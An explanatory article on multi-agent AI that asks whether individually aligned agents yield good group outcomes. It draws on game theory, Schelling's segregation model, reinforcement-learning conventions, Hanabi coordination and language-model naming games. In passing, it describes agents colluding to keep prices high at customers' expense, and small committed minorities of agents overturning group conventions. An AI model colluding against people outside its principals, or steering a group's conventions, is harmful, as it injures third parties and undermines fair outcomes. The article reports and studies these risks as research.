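# Whether individually aligned AI agents produce good outcomes as a population

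## What it means for agents to be aligned and for a population to turn out well

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking in information, choosing actions and carrying them out without a person approving every step. Many of today's agents are language-model agents. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. A developer turns the model into an agent by giving it a role, instructions and often tools such as a web browser. Another kind of agent, a reinforcement learner, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

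AI alignment research tries to make agents behave as people intend, and it has mostly examined one agent at a time. But agents now also negotiate with each other, divide up programming work and read what other agents have written. Whether agents that behave well alone also produce good results together is a separate question. An agent counts as individually aligned if it meets a stated standard of good behaviour when tested alone. The population-level outcome is the lasting pattern that many interacting agents produce, such as a shared convention, a depleted resource or a stable majority.

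In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "society" for a large set of agents that have their own objectives, make their own decisions and keep interacting under common rules. They judge that no existing system meets all these conditions, so experiments to date have studied partial versions. They also expect that agents competent at their own goals may still collectively produce inefficient, biased or unstable results.

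### How the question arose

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted uses of AI by how many people delegate to how many systems. The simplest case is one person delegating to one system, which they called single/single delegation, and they noted that most technical safety research dealt with it. They expected this case to lead to many people delegating to many systems. Once one person can hand a task to a powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will have reason to build their own.

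Critch and Krueger did not predict that this would go badly. They saw grounds for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They saw grounds for pessimism in the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they traced to trading algorithms deployed by competing parties. They concluded, as a value judgement, that researchers should work out the technical problems of many-to-many delegation before society urgently needs the answers.

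In 2019, Manheim described failures that arise among several over-optimised systems. In 2020, Clifton wrote a research agenda on conflict between advanced systems, and Dafoe and colleagues set out a programme they called cooperative AI. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalises the relation between principals, agents and outcomes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they ought to compete, as when sellers keep prices high. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still end in disaster.

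### Games and equilibria

The distinction between miscoordination and conflict comes from game theory, where a game is any interaction in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is stable in that sense, but it may still be bad for every player.

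In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other, so several outcomes can be stable. For example, a country can drive on the left or on the right, and either works if everyone does it. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on a United States rule, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described the same traffic scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules, so these results don't estimate how often agents would collide on real roads. But each agent had learned a rule that works in its own country, and would probably have passed a driving test there.

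Conflict looks different, as an example from Sourbut and colleagues shows. Two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6 to a car, or the beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car values the roads exactly as its passenger does. The motorway is then the better choice whatever the other car does. It is worth 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beachfront, and 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway. So both cars take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. With one car on each road, the passengers would average 4, and if the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger could average 4 a day.

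The problem is sharper in a social dilemma, where each party gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Suppose two agents can each hold back or grab. If both hold back, each principal gets 1,000. If only one grabs, its principal gets 1,001 and the other gets nothing. If both grab, each principal gets 1. Grabbing always gets an agent's principal one unit more, whatever the other agent does, so two faithful agents both grab and their principals get 1 each instead of 1,000. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player, two-action game can leave the principals arbitrarily far below their best achievable welfare, even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds to the other as well as it can.

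### Schelling's model of segregation

Such gaps also arise in a crowd, even when no agent has a reason to grab. In the classic demonstration, *Models of Segregation* (1969), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how individual choices about neighbours can separate two groups, and how much an observer can infer about those choices from the separation.

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) gives a fuller account and works through the cases by hand. One is a line of 70 residents in random order, 35 of each of two types. Each resident looks at the four nearest neighbours on either side and is content if at least four of those eight are of the same type. At the start, 26 residents are discontent. They take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest spot that satisfies the rule, without trying to foresee what the others will do.

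Each move changes the neighbourhood the resident leaves and the one they join, so some residents who were content become discontented. After the first round, eight residents are newly discontented. After the second, everyone is content, and the line consists of six blocks of a single type, each with between 6 and 16 residents. Across all residents, 81.5 per cent of neighbours are of the resident's own type, and 30 residents have no neighbour of the other type. No resident required more than half of their neighbours to be of their own type, so strictly alternating the two types along the line would also have satisfied everyone.

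Schelling got much the same result on a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 pieces and the rest empty. Under the same rule, that at least half of a piece's neighbours must be of its own type, the average share of like neighbours rose from 53 to about 83 per cent for one type and from 46 to about 80 per cent for the other. Starting from the same position but moving the pieces that broke the rule in a different order produced a sharper division, in which two-thirds of the pieces had no neighbour of the other type.

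Segregation climbs steeply as the share of like neighbours that residents demand rises from about 35 to 50 per cent. Like neighbours end up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when residents want about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, but by four to one or more when they want half. Schelling's explanation is that a higher demand has three effects that compound. It makes more residents discontented at the start, leads movers to surround themselves with more neighbours like them, and unsettles more of those who were content.

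Pancs and Vriend (2003) later showed that segregation follows even when every individual strictly prefers perfect integration and moves to the best available spot. Zhang (2011) reached a similar result in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, finding that mixed areas tip into segregation more easily than segregated ones tip back, so complete segregation prevails almost all of the time.

The model has little to offer as history. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences of income, and allowed that individual choice might matter less than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online guide to the literature, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation in America arose. The model's value lies in its mechanism, which also shows why individual preferences can't be reliably inferred from the population's outcome. In one variant, each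 resident wanted three like neighbours out of eight and did not care about the other type. Like neighbours still made up more than 75 per cent of the total, and an observer of the finished board could easily have concluded that the residents wanted to be in a majority.

### Several meanings of "aligned"

The residents in Schelling's model have a clear standard for contentment, and all of them meet it by the end. Studies of AI agents lack a common standard and use the word "aligned" to mean different things.

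In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) call an agent aligned when it follows its own default position on a disputed topic. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses as its baseline a language model's preference between two words before it interacts with any other agent; the clearest case is a model with no bias when alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure agents against a constitution, the written principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), aligned agents give humans resources that the agents could have spent on their own expansion.

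For Sourbut and colleagues an aligned agent is one that shares its principal's preferences, and they give this a formula. They write the principal's payoffs over all possible outcomes as û and the agent's as u. They first rescale both, so that two sets of payoffs that express the same preferences become identical. Alignment is then

IA = 1 − ½ m(û − u),

where û and u now stand for the rescaled payoffs and m measures the size of the difference between them. A value of 1 means identical preferences and a value of 0 means opposite ones. They score capability separately, as the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures given what the others do. A car that takes the wrong road may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and have miscalculated, and the two scores tell these cases apart.

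The yardsticks for a good population-level outcome vary along with the standards for the single agent.

| Study | A single agent is aligned if it ... | The population turns out well if ... |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | follows its own default position | the group settles where it would have settled from an even split |
| *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* | shows no bias when alone | the group's choices match its members' own leanings |
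| Shen and colleagues | follows the developer's constitution | the joint work scores well on ethics as well as on business value |
| Sourbut and colleagues | shares its principal's preferences | the principals' average welfare is near the highest achievable |
| *Interactive Alignment* | passes resources to humans | humans go on receiving a large share of output |

The same case can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Agents that keep prices high for competing sellers may raise their principals' average welfare while customers, who have no agents in that market, pay more. If all members of a group lean towards a harmful opinion and the group adopts it, the outcome matches their leanings perfectly, though it is still harmful. A finding that "aligned agents produced a misaligned group" therefore means little unless we know which row of the table it belongs to.

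Großmann (2026) makes a related criticism in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, noting that the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and two other teams use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The members of a failing group may therefore have had faults all along that testing each agent alone missed and interaction brought out. Großmann nonetheless concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that developers must establish it anew for the group. The experiments show only that agents meeting a particular standard alone, as far as anyone measured it, did not reliably produce a particular result together. The objection does not apply to the theorem of Sourbut and colleagues, which assumes perfect alignment from the start, but the theorem proves only that bad cases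 exist and does not show how common they are.

Großmann also insists that researchers specify the target of alignment before they see the outcome. If a bad outcome by itself proved that the agents were misaligned, the claim that aligned agents produce good outcomes would be true by definition and untestable.

### Why good agents can leave the outcome open

According to Sourbut and colleagues, good outcomes in a delegation game depend on four conditions: each agent shares its principal's preferences, each agent pursues them competently, the agents' aims are compatible, and the agents can coordinate. In general, all four are necessary, and together they are sufficient. Tests of a single agent measure its own preferences and competence. They don't settle the outcome in three situations, each of which is studied with different experiments and mathematics.

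Sometimes several outcomes are stable. Traffic can settle on driving on the left or on the right, and Schelling's model can settle into an alternating line or a line of solid blocks. A rule for the individual, such as "make way for ambulances" or "stay if half your neighbours are like you", is then compatible with more than one pattern, and the starting position or the order of moves determines which one results. When agents want the same thing, Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other.

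They are less hopeful about conflicts of interest, which may grow worse as agents become more capable. Closer alignment does not remove these conflicts either. Two cars that serve their passengers faithfully will both head for the motorway, and agents that represent people with opposed interests will have the same conflicts with each other. An arrangement between the agents, such as an agreement to take turns, could help, but no agent can bring it about alone.

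The mix of agents may also change. Critch and Krueger distinguish ordinary games, where a player may have reason to change its strategy, from situations where someone has reason to replace the player altogether. Their example is a business owner who hands her blog over to a search-optimisation firm piece by piece, because competitors who have done so outrank her, until she no longer writes any of it. AI agents are much easier to replace than blog writers, and their owners can copy the successful ones at little cost. If behaving well slows an agent's growth, as it does in *Interactive Alignment*, where agents can't use what they give to humans for their own growth, the best-behaved agents may be copied least. A test of the agents in use today would then describe a population that is already being replaced.

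## How agents trained by reinforcement learning settle on conventions

A convention is one of several stable ways a group of agents could act, and it lasts because each agent does best by following it as long as the others do. Reinforcement learners can arrive at a convention without planning, discussion or a leader, and their own history can determine which one they reach. They count as individually aligned only in the modest sense that each pursues the reward its designers gave it and gets better at this with practice.

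### How early accidents become fixed

Imagine 100 agents that meet in random pairs and choose left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what each side is worth. After every meeting it corrects the estimate for the side it chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. The agent usually picks the side with the higher estimate. Occasionally it tries the other, which researchers call exploration.

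At first the estimates are equal, so the agents choose at random. Suppose 55 of them happen to go left. An agent that goes left then finds a match about 55 per cent of the time, and one that goes right about 45 per cent. Estimates for left rise, so more agents go left, which raises the average reward for going left further. Eventually nearly everyone goes left, and the population is locked in because an agent that tries right almost always scores 0. If 55 had gone right at the start, the same agents with the same rewards would probably have settled on right.

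Agents may not lock into a convention, because each is learning about others that are also changing. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links these changes to instability and coordination failures.

### The stag hunt

Left and right are equally good, so it does no harm if chance decides between them. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, one convention is better for everybody. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and each earns the following:

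| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If a share p of the other hunters goes for stag, a stag hunter earns 4p on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so hunting stag is better only if p is above three-quarters. In a population that starts evenly split, stag hunters earn 2 and hare hunters earn 3, so the learners drift towards hare. This lowers what the remaining stag hunters earn, to 1.6 when their share has fallen to 40 per cent. Eventually everyone hunts hare and earns 3, although each would have earned 4 if all had hunted stag.

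All the hunters prefer the outcome where everyone hunts stag, and none would gain by switching to hare once the others hunt stag, so this is not a social dilemma. Each hunter has also learned correctly that hare brings a higher reward, given what the others are doing. Game theorists call the stag outcome payoff-dominant because everyone gets a higher reward from it. They call the hare outcome risk-dominant, which in a game like this means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, as an untrained learner is.

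Exploration doesn't correct the bias. Suppose each learner picks at random in a fraction ε of its hunts and otherwise takes the option it values more. If all of them favour stag, the share hunting stag is 1 − ε/2, and stag remains the better choice as long as ε is below one half. Heavier exploration can break up this convention. If all of them favour hare, the share hunting stag is ε/2, which is never more than one half, so stag never gives the higher average reward and exploration can't break up the convention.

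According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), independent learners that explore reach the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Researchers have designed learning rules to counter this, for example by giving agents high initial expectations of every option or by having them give less weight to early low payoffs. The paper treats such rules as ways to select an equilibrium rather than as improvements in learning. In the stag hunt, for example, a learner that ignored every day it came home with nothing would value stag at 4 and keep hunting it. Its estimate would be wrong, yet a population of such learners would earn more than a population of accurate ones, although one such learner among ordinary ones would usually come home with nothing.

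### Populations of learners

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) asked whether a population would converge on one norm if each agent kept meeting different partners. Their agents met in random pairs, played one round of a game with several equally good combinations of actions, and learned from the result, so no pair could develop a convention of its own. Norms could emerge from these encounters without anyone imposing them. Sen and Airiau also varied the population size, the mix of learning rules and the number of social groups.

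*Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) describes two traffic games. In one, drivers choose a side of the road. In the other, two drivers reach a junction together and one must yield, which is harder to settle because each would rather go first. The paper also cites Kittock's earlier criterion that a norm has emerged once at least 90 per cent of agents choose the same action. This criterion measures only agreement, so a population playing the stag hunt would meet it by settling on hare, even though everyone would do better if they all hunted stag.

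Unlike choosing a side, many conventions take sustained work and suit some members better than others. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of convention in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. "Model-free" agents form habits from past rewards rather than planning ahead. Twenty-four agents, each with its own neural network, moved around a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent earned a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It could replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripened much faster when more plants shared their colour. Everyone therefore gained if the field turned a single colour, but the agents had different favourites, and planting took time away from eating. Agents could also "zap" one another, which removed the target for 200 steps of an 8,000-step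 episode.

Four groups of six agents, each with its own favourite colour, kept replanting over one another's work and ate little. When the groups instead had 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each began by planting its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red, the largest group's favourite. Red spread across the field although fewer than half of the agents preferred it.

Besides group size, a colour's brightness and the strength of the agents' preferences could influence which colour prevailed. When the groups were equal in size, Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter in the agents' field of view, and that colour came to dominate, although brightness did not affect a berry's value. A group of 8 could also prevail over a group of 16 if its members preferred their colour strongly enough.

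The most striking lock-in occurred in a field that started entirely yellow. Agents with four different favourite colours left it yellow, zapped no one, and ate as much as the field could supply. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they didn't convert the field, although each red berry would have given them twice the reward.

The mathematics explains why no agent starts the conversion. Let F(x) be the growth of a colour that fills a share x of the field. An agent that converts a small share δ from yellow to red destroys F(1) − F(1 − δ) of yellow growth and creates F(δ) of red growth. The change pays only if the agent values red more than yellow by a factor of at least

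[F(1) − F(1 − δ)] / F(δ).

For example, if growth rose with the cube of the share and one agent could convert a tenth of the field, the loss would be 0.271 and the gain 0.001. Red would have to be worth 271 times as much as yellow for the agent to break even. Together, the agents could gain from making the change, but each learns only from its own rewards.

Agreement on the goal didn't guarantee success either. When all the agents had the same taste but the field started with five colours, planting stalled once about 58 per cent of the berries were one colour. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. In a further test, the mix of tastes varied from one episode to the next, and the agents failed to adjust their convention to whoever was present.

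Recent work suggests that simple learning of this kind also describes language-model agents, which have far richer abilities. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), such agents played a coordination game for up to 1,000 rounds. A predictive model based only on an agent's own recent payoffs predicted the agent's choices well above chance, as did one based only on its partners' recent behaviour. Both worked even while several conventions were still competing, so their success did not depend only on agents repeating a settled habit.

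### Agents with different histories

Agents that learn together can converge on one convention. If they learn separately, each may acquire a convention that works perfectly with its training partners but fails with the other agents. Self-play, the usual training method, makes such failures likely because an agent practises with copies of itself.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied agents that must cooperate with a stranger on the first attempt. In their first game, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. Strangers can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, strangers who guess among the other nine score about 0.11 on average, while strangers who both choose the odd one out score 0.9. Agents trained by self-play miss this solution.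 Copies that train together can agree on any of the nine levers worth 1, and separately trained pairs will usually agree on different ones.

The same failure appeared in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints to lay the cards in the right sequence, and a perfect score is 25. Twelve agents learned the game by self-play, using four network designs with three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

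Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, randomly relabels the card colours for each player separately during training, so that a private code that depends on a particular colour stops working. Formally, the goal is to find the strategy π that maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their joint score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each card was playable.

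| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An evaluator who tested each agent only with its own partner would have judged the four methods equally good.

The advantage also held with human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to its score with humans.

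Other-play requires the designer to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and the proof that it is the best choice assumes that the partner's designer uses it too. Agents trained with it also kept some private codes, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well methods like other-play work when implementation details differ, as they would between independent developers. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents for partners with different conventions and lets them observe what the partner does. In some versions of one 20-trial game, certain conventions earn higher rewards than others, so matching the partner does not always give the pair the best possible result.

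In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents write programs that play Hanabi. Each agent works alone and is told to prepare its program for unfamiliar partners and to avoid private conventions that work only with a copy of the same program. The title indicates a favourable result. This approach requires someone to know in advance that the agents will meet strangers and to make success with strangers the goal.

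### Learning to punish

Punishment can strengthen a convention, since an agent that departs from it then loses more than the benefit of matching the others. But agents must first learn how to punish and whom. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that a pointless rule can help agents learn this.

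Each trained population had 12 agents, and 8 of them foraged together in each episode. A berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every later berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The long delay made it very hard for agents to work out which berry had caused the drop. Without any rules, they never learned to avoid the poisonous kind.

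In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Other agents saw an agent that broke the taboo change colour, but it couldn't see its own mark. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 35 points from its target. The punisher lost 20 points for hitting an unmarked agent and gained 15 for hitting a marked one, so punishing an offender still reduced the group's total by 20 points. A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry, which the researchers called a "silly rule".

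Agents learned to avoid the poison under both sets of rules, and groups with rules eventually earned more than groups without them, even counting the reward they lost through punishment. The silly rule made learning faster but brought no lasting gain, as groups with it earned the most only in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten stretches and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. Groups with the silly rule had an advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth stretches, though only the results for the fourth and fifth held after correcting for ten comparisons.

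The order in which the agents learned explains the effect. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents can more easily learn which berries to avoid.

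In populations with only the useful rule, more punishment early in training was correlated with less poisoning later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker in populations with both rules (r = −0.39) and could be due to chance, since there were only 15 populations. Tests that placed single agents in an empty room with one object added support: agents trained with both rules were quicker to punish a marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry.

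### Whether sanctions select good norms

In that experiment, the researchers chose the taboos and supplied the reward for enforcing them. The agents enforced the useful rule and the silly one in the same way, and they could not tell from the punishments which was which. Effective enforcement is therefore not evidence that a rule is worth having. Boyd and Richerson made a similar point about human groups in a 1992 article on how punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else".

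Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge as well, without telling the agents which behaviour to forbid. Every agent could see a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent then received a bonus for punishing what the group would probably punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

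The researchers tested these agents in two games. In the first, set in a field of berries in three colours, half of the agents earned double for red berries, half earned double for green, and none preferred blue. In the second, a group had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Over 20 runs of the first game and 10 of the second, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than groups without it. They punished about as much as the other groups in the berry game and more in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from a change in how agents used punishment.

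Punishment helped only when agents aimed it at the same behaviour. This helps to explain why agents in Köster and colleagues' 2020 berry-field experiment established a convention more thoroughly when they could not zap each other. Agents that could zap had no shared standard for whom to zap, and could use the beam to remove competitors.

The convention a group settled on was often arbitrary. Some of the groups that Vinitsky and colleagues trained settled on planting blue berries, although blue was no member's favourite. Either red or green would have given half of the members twice as much reward per berry and the other half no less. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group then enforced it.

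The stag hunt shows how much such sanctions affect which convention a population adopts. Suppose the hunters impose a fine of 1 on anyone who departs from what most of them are doing. If more than half hunt stag, hunting hare now yields 2 and hunting stag yields more than 2, so the population moves to stag. Without the fine, more than three-quarters would have had to hunt stag at the start. If fewer than half hunt stag, the fine falls on the stag hunters and the population moves to hare. The fine helps stag here only because stag needed more than half the population without it. If hare yielded 1 instead of 3, stag would win without fines from any starting share above a quarter, and the same fine would raise that threshold to a half. Sanctions that follow the majority therefore establish whichever convention is ahead early on, whether it is good or bad. To bring an evenly split population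 to stag in the original game, someone would have to decide in advance that hunting hare is the offence and fine it by more than 1.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to intervene even to stabilise a norm, by stopping the classifiers from learning after a fixed period. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then declined. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the record contains no new examples of its punishment, and the classifiers stop recognising it as an offence. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full public record.

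The learning rule might select the better convention where sanctions don't do so reliably. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that, in one case, learning settles on the outcome that gives the worst-off player as much as possible. By that standard, stag is the better convention in the stag hunt, because the worst-off hunter gets 4 instead of 3. But the standard considers only the players, so competing sellers that learned this way might still settle on high prices at their customers' expense.

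## Biases that appear in groups of language models but not in single ones

Groups of language-model agents also settle on conventions, even though their underlying model doesn't change during play. An agent adapts only because its prompt for each choice includes a record of its most recent interactions. Among reinforcement learners, chance often decides between equally good conventions, but groups of language models often settle on the same option run after run, even though a member tested alone with an empty memory shows no preference for it. A group has a collective bias when it settles on one option more often than its members' individual preferences would suggest.

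### The naming game

The usual test is the naming game, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted it for language models as follows:

1. Every agent starts with an empty memory.
2. The program draws two agents at random.
3. Each agent chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list for each agent every time.
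4. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's memory records its own word, its partner's word and the result, and keeps only the last five meetings.
6. The program draws another pair and repeats the steps.

The agents never learn that they belong to a group. Their instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the model must choose for Player 1 to earn as many points as possible. Agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner, but they get no separate reward if the whole group agrees.

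Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters as the possible names. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter quickly took over. Groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had a convention by round 15, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and a group of 24 agreed even when it could choose from all 26 letters.

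Some letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable, and the most frequent winners differed between models. Biases in single agents explain part of this. Given the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did groups of them. With ten letters that did not include A, single Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still had measurable biases. A statistical test detected no bias in single Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but their groups still seemed to settle on some letters more often than others. The evidence for these two models is weak because it comes from 20 and 27 runs spread over ten letters.

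### How neutral agents acquire a bias

The evidence is clearer in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Single agents of all four models chose M 48.7 to 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But in groups, M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it won in 26 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a collective bias in Claude is weak.

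To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 agents chose in their first three meetings. In the first, the agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. In the second, an agent that had matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had failed to match switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. This rule is the same for both letters, and overall the agents still chose them about equally often.

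Agents stopped treating M and Q symmetrically in the third meeting. The table shows how often they followed the same rule when it pointed to M and when it pointed to Q.

| The agent's first two meetings | Follows the rule when it points to M | Follows the rule when it points to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, switched, failed again | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched, then failed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed, switched, then matched | 100.0% | 99.6% |
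| Matched twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

In the first row of the table, one agent plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M. Another agent has the same experience with the letters exchanged. Both have failed twice, and under the rule each should switch again. The first agent switches back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, but the second switches back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. The eight histories in the table are about equally likely, so agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time in their third meeting. The first row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 per cent.

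Once M is slightly more common, it spreads as an early majority does among reinforcement learners. Testing an agent with an empty memory can't detect the imbalance, which lies in how the agent responds to a mixed history, because the agent gets such a history only by meeting others. Even a test after one meeting could mislead. In another set of figures for Llama 3.1, agents leaned slightly towards Q in their second choice, but the groups still converged on M.

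The bias can arise without the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that lacked this training, using two random strings between which it was initially neutral. It chose one of them 50.6 per cent of the time in its first meeting and 63 per cent in its second.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

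A committed minority is a set of agents that always hold one position, whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a group that had agreed on one letter for so long that every ordinary agent's memory contained only that letter. They then added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest number of them that could convert the whole group within a limited time.

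| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q. The imbalance that helps M to win at the start also helps it to survive. An ordinary agent that plays M and has one failure against a committed Q player in its memory tends to return to M, whereas an agent in a group that has agreed on Q switches more easily after a similar failure. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents. In Claude groups, which had shown the weakest collective bias, M and Q were equally hard to overturn.

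In experiments with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found a critical size of about 25 per cent. The figures for language models vary so widely that a general threshold would be little help in protecting a group of agents. These figures are also rough, because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

### Whether the models are replaying what they have read

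Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions arise from interaction, because language models were probably trained on the scientific literature on coordination games and may simply reproduce its results. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge.

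In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that the models had described a two-player game. When asked directly, every model they tested responded as if it faced a single opponent. If agents had rigidly followed the advice to repeat a successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the group might never have agreed. A memorised script would also not explain why a committed minority can overturn an established convention, or why groups of different models favour different words.

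The reply is more convincing about bias than about agreement. Knowing that such games end in agreement gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. But some of the agreement may need little interaction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Agents formed conventions with ten of the twelve models, largely because they already favoured the same names. Every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent instead saw them in a separate random order, agents using seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, which suggests some real negotiation.

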